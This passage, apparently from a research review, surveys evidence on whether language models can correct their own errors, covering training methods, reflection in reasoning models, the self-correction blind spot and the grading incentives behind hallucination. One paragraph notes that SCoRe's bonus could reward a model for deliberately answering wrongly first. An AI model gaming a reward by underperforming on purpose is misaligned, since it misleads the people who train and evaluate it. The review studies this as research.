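Fine-tuning the model to correct its own answers failed in two ways. First, the training examples contained the original model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones. As it trained on the paired solutions, it got better at correcting the original model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own. Second, when the training data also included right solutions left unchanged, the model learned to leave its own answers unchanged, and it neither corrected nor spoiled any of them.

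Reinforcement learning avoids the first problem because the model practices on its own mistakes, but ordinary reinforcement learning still led to the second. A model can earn the full reward by answering correctly at first and then repeating its answer, which works as well on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes.

SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for the second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. This forces it to improve between attempts. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

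$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive number, ideally above 1. Changing a wrong answer to a right one adds a bonus of $\alpha$, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts $\alpha$, and leaving correctness unchanged adds nothing.

With the bonus, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns $1+\alpha$ in total, while two right answers earn 2, so when $\alpha$ is above 1 a model could earn more by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. There is little sign that this happened, since accuracy on the first attempt rose by 7.4 points in math and fell by only 1.3 points in a separate coding experiment with Gemini 1.0 Pro.

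In one correction, the trained model was finding the remainder when $4 \times 6 \times 8$ is divided by 7. It first wrote that the product, 192, leaves a remainder of 1. On review, it replaced 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and got $4 \times 6 \times 1 = 24$, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

Kumar and colleagues report that reviewing its own answers lowered a model's accuracy in math by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The initial loss was unusually large, perhaps because the review instruction began by suggesting that there might be an error. With a different set of review prompts, the untrained model lost only one point.

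The coding results are stronger evidence that a model can learn to fix its mistakes. Before training, the model fixed 7.9% of its programs on review and broke 4.9%. After training, it fixed 15.2% and broke 3.0%. A model fine-tuned on paired solutions was almost as good as SCoRe at repairing another model's programs, but reviewing its own programs lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. Success at correcting others' errors is therefore a poor predictor of self-correction.

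### Second thoughts in reasoning models

Reasoning models often reach an answer in their thinking, write something like "let me check" without being asked, and keep going. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 reasoning traces on math problems from each of eight open reasoning models and used another model to mark every point where a possible answer appeared. Human reviewers checked 426 of these marks and agreed with 94% of them.

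More than 90% of the reflections (the text between one possible answer and the next) either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. In most cases, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first possible answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 90% figure understates the value of reflection, because a model that is already right should confirm its answer. The error rate is a better measure. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first possible answer, it got 19.1% of the problems wrong on average, compared with 15.3% when it could continue. The extra thinking reduced errors by about a fifth, although some of the difference may come from software that stopped the model too soon. The study also doesn't count mistakes that a model corrects before its first answer.

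Training on more reflection mainly improved the first answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on reasoning that contained either one possible answer or six. Training on six answers raised final accuracy by about four points more than training on one, but better reflection accounted for only 0.3 points of that difference. Examples in which reflection fixed a mistake were no more useful for training than examples in which it confirmed a correct answer.

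Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. It raised the first-answer accuracy of two other models by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but raised the contribution of reflection by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. Kumar and colleagues' argument implies this pattern when training rewards only the final answer, because a correct first answer then receives the same reward as a corrected mistake.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *FoE*. They compared the first solution in a model's thinking with later ones, leaving out cases where both were right. Across five open models and two hard tests, the first solution was right and the later one wrong in 13% to 21% of the remaining cases, while the reverse happened in only 1% to 7%.

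Jiang and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Kang and colleagues, even for the same model and test. On problems from a 2025 math competition, Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's later solutions spoiled 15.5% of these cases and fixed 5.4%. Kang and colleagues found that stopping the same model at its first answer lowered its accuracy from 70.8% to 65.0%. The studies may measure different things, since a model can get a wrong result from a second method and still give its correct first answer as its final one.

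Jiang and colleagues also inserted hints that Qwen3-8B had made an early error into the model's thinking. When a hint came during the first solution, the model properly corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. When it came during later solutions, the model usually either refused to correct the error (31.1%) or changed the wording but continued with the same faulty logic (64.2%). If this pattern is general, a check is more useful before a model finishes its first solution than after.

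### Newer models and answers that are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable recent results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They asked newer models to review their answers to several kinds of question, including logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. In the logic puzzles, the model has to find true or false values for a set of variables that satisfy every condition in a formula. Such values can be very hard to find, but checking them only requires going through the conditions one by one. The table gives the percentage of answers that were right before and after the review. The brackets show the percentages of all answers that the review fixed and spoiled.

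| Model | Logic puzzles | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 (32.5 fixed, 2.1 spoiled) | 9.5 → 12.5 (9.0 fixed, 6.0 spoiled) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 (17.9 fixed, 0 spoiled) | 11.0 → 13.5 (11.0 fixed, 8.5 spoiled) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 (14.5 fixed, 0.4 spoiled) | 13.5 → 20.0 (15.0 fixed, 8.5 spoiled) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 (22.6 fixed, 0.4 spoiled) | 16.5 → 23.5 (15.5 fixed, 8.5 spoiled) |
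| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 (3.0 fixed, 0 spoiled) | 34.2 → 35.4 (10.6 fixed, 9.3 spoiled) |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the expert questions.)

The puzzle results are strong evidence of self-correction. The models fixed many wrong answers and changed almost no right answers to wrong ones, as Kamoi and colleagues would expect when answers are easy to check. Stav and colleagues found the same tendency within BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy each task's answers were to verify, and a review tended to help more on tasks rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65).

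The gains on expert questions are less convincing. Claude Haiku first answered 11% of the questions correctly, then changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5% of all questions, about as many as if it had chosen again at random. Random changes could even have raised its score, because 11% is below the level of guessing on questions with nine or fewer options. The gains for Haiku, Mistral and Gemini 2.5 Pro on these questions were also not statistically significant.

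Claude Haiku also revised too much in Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner find several target words. It replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved, but only the two Gemini models' gains were significant.

Stav and colleagues compared each review only with the model's first answer. They didn't test whether several independent attempts would have helped more than a review with the same amount of computation, as such attempts did for GPT-3.5 in 2023. For the logic puzzles, an ordinary program could also check every attempt and keep one that works.

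## Correcting an error in the user's words but not in its own

When a model reviews a wrong answer and leaves it unchanged, it may be unable to recognize the mistake, or it may have the ability but not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025; revised 2026) separates these possibilities by testing models on the same error in the user's message and in the model's own turn. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the necessary knowledge but doesn't apply it to its own text. Tsui calls this difference the self-correction blind spot. The paper mainly covers 14 open models that are not reasoning models or had their thinking switched off.

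### One error in two places

In Tsui's simplest example, the model is given the question of what 1 + 1 equals, along with the wrong answer, 3. When the assistant's turn already contained "The answer is 3", the model could add to that turn or end it, and it ended it without correcting the error. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model explained in a new turn that the answer is 2.

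The blind spot compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two versions:

$$B = 1-\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}$$

Suppose a model recovers from 28% of errors in its own turn and from 80% of the same errors in the user's message. Its blind spot is $1 - 0.28/0.80 = 0.65$, or 65%. A model that recovers equally often in both cases scores 0%, and one that never recovers from errors in its own turn scores 100%.

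Tsui used three sets of questions:

- **Trivial questions** (286). These ask, for example, which letter comes after A, and the planted answer is wrong.
- **School math** (1,313). GPT-4.1 put one mistake into a correct solution and carried it through to a wrong answer.
- **Harder math** (448). The mistakes are ones that language models had really made. One problem asks how many ways a committee of five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent can sit around a table with each party together. The faulty solution counts 60 orders for each group of five instead of 120, and so gets 7,200 instead of 28,800.

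The table shows how often, on average, the 14 models reached the right answer. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School math | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder math | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%, but it varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with thinking off, corrected about one of the 286. The effect also appeared outside math. In puzzles about tracking objects as they change places, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 99.6% of cases when the error was in the user's message, but in only 9.6% when it was in its own turn.

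Claude Sonnet 4 had an average blind spot of 41.4%. The gap was largest on the trivial questions, where the model recovered from 99.7% of errors in the user's message but 42.7% of errors in its own turn, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the gap. Few other closed models can be tested this way, because the test requires the model to continue a half-written reply.

### What else changes with the role

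Moving the error from the user's message to the model's own reply also changes what the model has to do next. If a user writes "What is 1 + 1? The answer is 3", the model has to begin a new reply, and the user seems to want a reaction to that answer. If the model itself has just written "The answer is 3", it is at a natural place to stop. Part of the blind spot may therefore be a tendency to end a reply that looks finished.

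Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from turn position, and draws a conclusion only about role, not authorship. Other designs also have problems. Asking a model to review an answer hints at a mistake, and when Kumaran and colleagues attributed an answer to another model, they also changed other wording.

Another reason tests with injected errors may understate a model's reluctance to correct itself is that the model didn't write those errors. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) separately varied whose turn a text appeared in and who had written it. Models judged text in their own turn most leniently when they had written it themselves, while telling a model that it was the author had little effect.

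But such tests could overstate the model's knowledge. Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented each model with its own mistakes in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and question set. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 9.9% of cases on one set of math problems, compared with 65.2% for the injected errors in school math.

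Harder problems explain only a little of this difference. When Tsui left out the two hardest sources of problems, Llama's rate rose only to 12.4%. The bigger reason is probably that a model's real mistakes tend to be on problems it can't solve, whereas GPT-4.1 also put mistakes into solutions to problems the model could have solved.

The blind-spot formula is uninformative for these natural errors, because Tsui selected cases where the model had failed to correct itself, which makes the numerator zero. Tsui describes the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of mistakes that the models had the knowledge to catch. Some of those corrections may be luck, since a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds without any change of role. At least for small models, fixing most natural errors seems to take more than a change of role.

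### Correction words in the training data

Tsui argues that the blind spot arises because ordinary fine-tuning data contains almost no examples of a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. To test this, Tsui counted words that often begin a correction, including "Wait", "But", "However", "No" and "Hmm". In five datasets for ordinary fine-tuning, the typical example contained none of these words, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large collections of reasoning models' output, the typical example contained 30 in one collection and 170 in the other.

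These counts exaggerate the difference in self-correction because reasoning models write far more text per example, and "but" and "however" usually have nothing to do with fixing a mistake. A third dataset for teaching models to write out their thinking, s1K-1.1, also had a median of zero.

A training experiment provides better evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The blind spot fell by 76.0%. On school math, the model recovered from 1.9% of the errors in its own turn before training and 36.3% after. Its recovery rate for errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also narrowed the gap, but by much less than the improvement on its own errors did. More than 98% of the training examples weren't about math, so the model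 probably learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than new mathematics.

The experiment shows that correction examples can reduce the blind spot. It doesn't prove that a lack of these examples caused it, since they could help even if the blind spot had another cause.

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. It raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with thinking on. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. All three words suggest that a correction is coming and also keep the model from ending its turn. Testing a neutral word would show how much of the gain comes from continuing to write. Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so these results don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

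### Learning to correct before fine-tuning

The success of so little training suggests that Llama could already correct mistakes. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu et al., 2024) studied how a model acquires this ability by training small models from scratch on artificial math problems. In these problems, each quantity depends on others, and the most common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before knowing the ones it depends on. The researchers added these false starts to the training solutions, each followed by a special token meaning "go back" and then a correct step.

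With false starts in the training text at a rate of 50%, accuracy on the hardest problems in one set rose from 78% to 94%, even though the model had seen fewer problems because the total amount of text was the same. The model also didn't learn to make mistakes on purpose. One trained with a 20% rate went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

Models trained only on correct solutions also showed internal signs of their mistakes. A classifier that read their internal activity detected about 60% of the first mistakes as soon as the model had named the wrong quantity. But these models hadn't learned to correct mistakes, and making them rewrite a sentence after each detected mistake raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%.

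Ye and colleagues also tried to add the skill later. LoRA training on the same kind of corrections didn't significantly improve a model previously trained only on correct solutions. Training all of its parameters worked, but required about as much data as the original training. This seems to contradict Tsui's result with 5,306 examples. The results probably differ because Llama had been trained on ordinary text, which includes arguments, forum threads and other writing in which people correct mistakes, while the original training data in the artificial experiment contained no corrections.

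*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) provides some support for this. Essential AI tested 40 saved copies of OLMo-2 models from different points in pretraining, before any chat training, on six sets of questions. Each question came with faulty reasoning followed by "Wait,". The model corrected at least one mistake introduced by the researchers in 231 of the 240 combinations of copy and question set, and at least one of its own in 154. Correcting a single mistake is an easy threshold to meet, but accuracy generally rose with more pretraining. The models' own mistakes were also harder to fix regardless of who made them, because the researchers kept only questions that every copy of the same size had answered wrong for the self-correction test.

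### The role direction

If the ability is present before fine-tuning, something has to keep a chat model from using it on text in its own turn. Tsui looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. Tsui recorded these numbers at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the difference:

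$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{model}}-h_i^{\text{user}}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of numbers for error $i$, and $d$ is what Tsui calls the conversational-role direction. Tsui then left the error in the model's turn and subtracted a multiple of $d$ from the internal representation, a technique called steering. This makes the representation more like that of a user's error without changing the text. The table gives the share of correct answers on school math.

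| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in model's turn, no steering | 1.9% | 19.0% |
| Steering at strength 3 | 25.8% | 31.4% |
| Steering at strength 5 | 31.4% | 60.8% |
| Random direction at strength 5 | 2.8% | 19.2% |
| Error in user's message | 65.2% | 89.5% |

Steering closed about half of the gap for Llama and three-fifths for Qwen, while a random change of the same size did almost nothing. The direction that Tsui calculated from school math also worked on the harder problems. On the trivial questions, it helped Llama more at strength 3 than at strength 5, and Qwen's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. This is good evidence that the internal representation of role affects whether these two models correct an error. The finding may not apply to every model, since Li and colleagues found a clear internal mark for assistant text in only 13 of 25.

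It is less certain what the direction represents. At the highest strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a user's message. So the direction may partly represent whose turn it is to write, which is the same difference in turn position that the behavioral test couldn't remove.

"Wait" doesn't work by changing the represented role. Tsui found that it barely moved the representation along the direction, equivalent to steering at a strength of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen. Tsui concludes that at least two nearly independent mechanisms can trigger a correction, and suggests that "Wait" relies on an association, learned in pretraining, between such words and reconsidering.

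### A mathematical account

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, proposed that the blind spot arises when small disturbances grow as a model writes. They describe the model's internal state at each token as the previous state plus an update:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + f(h_{t-1}, x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. The matrix $J_t$ describes how a small change in one state affects the next, and the product of these matrices over $T$ tokens, $F_T$, describes how a change at the start affects the state at the end. Its spectral radius $\rho$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, determines whether a disturbance grows or fades when the matrix acts on it repeatedly. According to their main theorem, the blind spot occurs exactly when $\rho \geq 1$.

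The theorem assumes this form for the update, a limit on the size of each $J_t$, and a single largest eigenvalue. Transformers don't update their state this way. A transformer adds updates from layer to layer while processing one token, but it starts afresh on the next token and uses attention to draw on earlier ones. The proof also treats a user's error as a token and a model's error as a disturbance of the internal state. But a model's error is also a token once the model has written it, and Tsui injected both versions as text in the experiment.

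A second theorem is meant to predict when a word such as "Wait" will work. If $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the word changes the internal state, the condition is

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is above 1, the right-hand side is negative, so any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is empty in this range, but under their theory this is exactly where the blind spot occurs. To explain Tsui's result, they use $\rho = 0.95$, a value at which, by their first theorem, there is no blind spot to remove. Their proof also derives the condition with the opposite inequality and then reverses it.

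In their measurements, two ordinary language models had $\rho$ above 1 and blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, while two reasoning models had $\rho$ below 1 and blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. But the two pairs also differ in training, which could explain the difference in blind spots just as well. The main results table is also hard to reconcile with these numbers. The four models' rates average about 36%, but the table gives an average blind spot of 64.5% without any remedy, the same as Tsui's average for 14 models. The theory therefore adds little to the evidence about causes.

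### When a model's thinking goes wrong

Reasoning models had small blind spots in Tsui's tests, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own turn than when it was in the user's message. On school math, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning reached the right answer in 91.6% of cases with the error in its own turn and 88.9% with the error in the user's message. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, began 72.5% of its continuations with "Wait". But the 8-billion-parameter version of the Llama model had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

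Recovering from an error in its own reasoning is a harder test for a model. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) started from correct reasoning by nine open reasoning models. They cut the reasoning off at one of five points, changed the last step or added a new one, and let the same model continue eight times. Some changes introduced a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, and others inserted random characters or a passage from Wikipedia. The models usually reached the right answer in most of the eight attempts. The two strongest kept more than 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with the model's own reasoning between them.

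The earlier results in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) look very different. The researchers started a model's thinking with a complete wrong solution, a solution to a slightly different question, or reasoning about something unrelated. Accuracy fell sharply, by as much as 92% of its original level. Large models identified unrelated reasoning almost perfectly when asked about it separately, but often continued with it when it was in their own thinking. In 29 of the 30 failures the researchers read, the model reconsidered at least once, but only to check a detail within the wrong line of thought.

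Both studies included several of the same DeepSeek models, so the choice of models can't explain why the results disagree. The disagreement probably comes from the size of the disruption. Von Recum and colleagues changed one step in otherwise correct reasoning and used only problems that all nine models had solved. The models tested by Yang and colleagues had no correct work of their own to return to, and the wrong solutions came from a weaker model that had followed its mistake through to a final answer.

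Models also struggle with wrong openings much shorter than a full solution. In *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025), models continued from the first 15% of an incorrect answer, and accuracy fell by up to 27.5%. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a gap of 19.88 points for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model given a flawed opening. The gap shrank to 7.81 points when the model could also see other attempts at the same problem. A mistake at the start may do more damage because it affects the choice of method and everything after it. von Recum and colleagues likewise found that earlier changes did more harm.

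"Wait" is much less effective against these longer errors. When Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" after the misleading thoughts, accuracy rose by 15 to 34 percentage points for wrong solutions and for full solutions to a different question, but reached at most about half its normal level. An instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference. In *Well Begun, Half Done*, adding "wait" or "however" also failed to make models recover from a bad start.

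Von Recum and colleagues also measured how often models expressed doubt. About 15% of sentences did so in undisturbed reasoning, and the share rose right after most of the changes the researchers made to it. When another model rewrote the reasoning in more confident language but kept the content the same, the share fell to about 8% in the text that followed. This rewriting lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. The result fits Tsui's view that correction words help models recover, although rewriting also changes other features of style.

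On logic problems, adding "Wait" after a change usually raised the share of problems that a model solved in most attempts, but by no more than a few points. The main exception was unrelated reasoning inserted early, where the gain was 20.5 points. After a correct step written by another model, "Wait" changed the result by less than one point. This is some evidence that the word doesn't push reasoning models away from correct work, though only on problems they could already solve.

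After a wrong step, most of the models wrote between 9% and 32% more reasoning than before, but Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote almost five times as much. A model with a strict limit on the length of its reasoning might reach that limit before it recovers.

Natural failures look more like the long disruptions. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined 484 wrong answers to math problems from four models and classified 89% as cases where the model made an early mistake and then built a consistent argument on it. The share was lowest for the largest model, at 80%. But the sample contains only wrong answers, so it can't show how often models correct an early mistake instead of building on it.

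Further training can help models recover from errors. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), models trained by continuing from the openings of failed attempts recovered from misleading openings better than models with ordinary training did. However, they benefited slightly less from correct openings.

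## Three explanations compared: consistency, context and training

A model that repeats 1899 after reading evidence for 1889 could be doing so for different reasons. Researchers have proposed three main explanations:

- **Consistency-seeking.** The model gives a claim extra weight because the claim is its own. The same words from someone else would influence it less.
- **Context-following.** The model continues or trusts whatever text is in its context, whoever wrote it.
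- **Training artifact.** The model's training data rarely showed a writer retracting a statement, and its training rewards favored immediate answers.

Consistency-seeking and context-following are competing explanations of what a model does with its earlier answer. The training explanation is about why it does so, and it is compatible with both, because a model could have learned either to favor its own words or to go along with any text in its context. Evidence that training matters therefore doesn't settle whether a model treats its own words differently from other text.

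Three versions of the same conversation can separate ownership from context. Let $K_{\text{hidden}}$ be how often a model keeps its first answer when that answer isn't visible, $K_{\text{other}}$ how often it does so when the answer is visible but credited to someone else, and $K_{\text{own}}$ how often it does so when the answer is visible as its own. Then

$$K_{\text{own}}-K_{\text{hidden}}=\underbrace{(K_{\text{own}}-K_{\text{other}})}_{\text{ownership}}+\underbrace{(K_{\text{other}}-K_{\text{hidden}})}_{\text{presence}}$$

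If a model only seeks consistency, the presence term is zero. If it only follows its context, the ownership term is zero.

### Changing the name on an answer

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, seeing its own answer made Gemma 3 12B keep that answer 19.4 percentage points more often. When the prompt credited the answer to another model, seeing it made Gemma keep it 1.9 points less often. By this measure, the whole effect comes from presenting the answer as Gemma's own.

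*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) found almost the reverse. The experiment used Qwen3.5-27B with thinking off, though the prompt asked for a few sentences of reasoning. The questions were multiple-choice and covered academic subjects, and the main results come from those the model answered correctly only some of the time. After the model had answered a question by itself, Ni gave it the question again with a note in which "another participant" named a wrong option. Before the note, the model saw either no earlier answer, its own reasoning and answer as its previous turn, or the same text quoted as another participant's solution.

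When nothing came before the note, 27.6% of the model's right answers became wrong, compared with 5.2% when there was no note. Showing the model its own solution reduced the note's effect by 22.3 points, and showing it the quoted solution reduced the effect by 22.2 points. When the note came with a persuasive false argument, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points. Ni's data can't rule out an ownership effect of about five points, which would still be much smaller than the effect in Gemma.

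Replaying the model's earlier reasoning also made it keep wrong answers more often. A note that just named the right option corrected 80.2% of the model's wrong answers when nothing came before it, but only 23.3% when the model saw its earlier reasoning. Part of that gap existed without a note. After allowing for this, the replay still reduced the note's effect by 40 percentage points.

The two experiments may disagree because they showed the models different things. Gemma was shown a single letter, and the only reason to believe it is the reliability of whoever chose it. The Qwen experiment used a worked solution, which can be convincing regardless of who wrote it. The most useful comparison would be a conclusion without any working, credited to someone else. Ni included this condition, but the length limit cut off about a fifth of the replies, so the direction of the result is uncertain.

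Qwen did respond to names in another part of the study, where a wrong note did more harm when it was attributed to the session's organizer or a named professor than when it was attributed to another participant. The difference was about 10 points for a bare note and 25 for a note with a false argument. Strict context-following, in which the author makes no difference, therefore doesn't describe this model either. A model may instead weigh each piece of text by how reliable its stated source seems, and treat itself as one source among several.

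Ratings of the same answer under different names also suggest that ownership has only a small effect. Satla and Nagaraj found that models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Compared with answers with no named author, models rated "own" answers 0.058 points higher and "another model's" answers 0.047 points lower. About half of the gap may therefore come from marking others down, although the lower ratings could be due to chance. In a separate test, 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer under either label. This left no uncorrected errors to compare, so the test can't show whether ownership affects correction.

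### Admitting an error and relying on it

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, report a much larger effect of the label on a different outcome, which was how often a model explicitly said that a false step was wrong. They planted the false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's written thoughts and then told the model to audit its reasoning. In other versions, they also repeated the step in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory.

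The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of the combinations, at least one outside label significantly raised the rate of explicit correction, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, identified 16.7% of the planted errors in math when they were only in its thoughts and 70% when they were also in the memory block. Repeating the error within the thoughts raised the rate by only 6.7 points, so repetition doesn't explain the improvement.

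The final answers changed much less. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false step, and relabeling the step changed final accuracy by no more than 17 points in either direction. None of these changes was statistically significant, although 30 problems are too few to detect a moderate change. The label clearly affects whether a model points out the error, but these results don't establish that the label affects whether the model relies on the error.

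Chen and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from its own thoughts 83.3% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% when the claim came from outside. This gap may overstate any ownership effect. The 83.3% is exactly what remains after subtracting the 16.7% of explicit corrections from 100%, so it may include cases where the model reached the right answer without explicitly correcting the claim. The low figure for outside claims also depended on the prompt. Adding one sentence instructing the model to treat the memory block as true and not check it raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%.

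The researchers attribute the label's effect to instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to respond to requests. It gives the model a lot of practice at responding to outside messages but little at rejecting sentences in its own thoughts. This account supports two of the explanations because it uses training to explain why the model treats its own text differently from everyone else's.

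### What each explanation predicts

Experimenters can also change the content of earlier replies without changing the label. Suppose a model's history is full of wrong running totals, and its next task is to add a new number. It can add the number correctly to the last total even if that total is wrong, so consistency with past answers doesn't predict a new mistake. Context-following does, because the history is a series of examples of wrong addition.

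Researchers can test the third explanation by changing the training. If models persist with wrong answers because their training data contained few mistakes followed by corrections, adding such examples should make them correct themselves more often. The table compares these predictions with the results.

| Change | Consistency-seeking predicts | Context-following predicts | Training artifact predicts | Result |
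|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the answer to someone else | The effect disappears | The effect remains | Either | Disappeared for a single letter (Kumaran and colleagues); remained for a worked solution (Ni) |
| Add past errors that the next answer needn't defend | No new errors | More new errors | Either | More new errors without thinking (Sinha and colleagues) |
| Train on mistakes followed by corrections | No prediction | No prediction | More self-correction | Blind spot fell by 76% (Tsui) |

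The training explanation's flexibility is also a weakness, because it can fit almost any result unless it specifies what the training data contained. It becomes testable when researchers can count the corrections in a dataset or change which behavior is rewarded.

### Training on other people's text

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, which people usually wrote. Let $y^*$ be a training document. The model learns to minimize

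$$-\sum_t \log P(y^*_t \mid y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1})$$

When a model writes a reply, it continues from tokens it generated itself, some of which may be wrong, whereas in training it continued from existing text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A model trained mainly on correct solutions has seen few examples of what should follow a mistake.

Exposure bias is a reason to expect one error to lead to more, but it doesn't explain why a model would defend the error. To do that, the model must also have learned that later sentences normally agree with earlier ones, as they do in most published writing. Tsui adds that fine-tuning reinforces this pattern, because people who write example answers or rate replies tend to prefer polished ones, and synthetic training data often reflects their choices.

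Exposure bias doesn't depend on who made the mistake, so it fits context-following better than consistency-seeking. It should also be weaker in models trained with reinforcement learning, because they train on their own output. Sinha and colleagues note that a group led by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for exposure bias in 2015. But if each training problem consists of one request and one reply, the model learns to recover from a mistake within a reply but gets no training in withdrawing an answer several turns later.

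A model can learn to correct itself and still not do so in every situation. Qwen3 uses the same parameters in its thinking and non-thinking modes, but Tsui found a large blind spot only with thinking off. The training must have included self-correction, but the model learned to use it mainly with thinking on.

### Why grading rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines how models are rewarded for answering when they are uncertain. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer, an "I don't know" or a request for more information. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right.

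Nine of the ten widely used tests the researchers checked gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, though under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a passable answer that contains invented facts. The researchers argue that training favors models that guess because companies want high scores on such tests.

This explains premature commitment well. A model that answers "three hours" after the fourth piece of Jay's snowball problem might be right, while one that asks whether any snowballs melt would score zero on a test that allows only one reply. The reinforcement learning experiment on sharded conversations supports this explanation, because rewarding only correct answers made Qwen3-1.7B worse at recognizing incomplete requests.

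The argument explains persistence less well. Suppose a model first answers 1899, then learns about the centenary and gives 1889 a probability of 0.9. If the test grades its next answer, switching to 1889 scores 0.9 points on average, and repeating 1899 scores at most 0.1. Right-or-wrong grading therefore rewards a change of answer when the evidence supports one. A single-turn test neither rewards nor penalizes retractions, so it would leave any habit from earlier training in place.

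Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, and at 0.9 it costs nine. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as two points, but the formula gives three.) A model that is 60% sure of "three hours" should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and hold back at 0.75. To reward a useful question as well, the test would also have to let the conversation continue.

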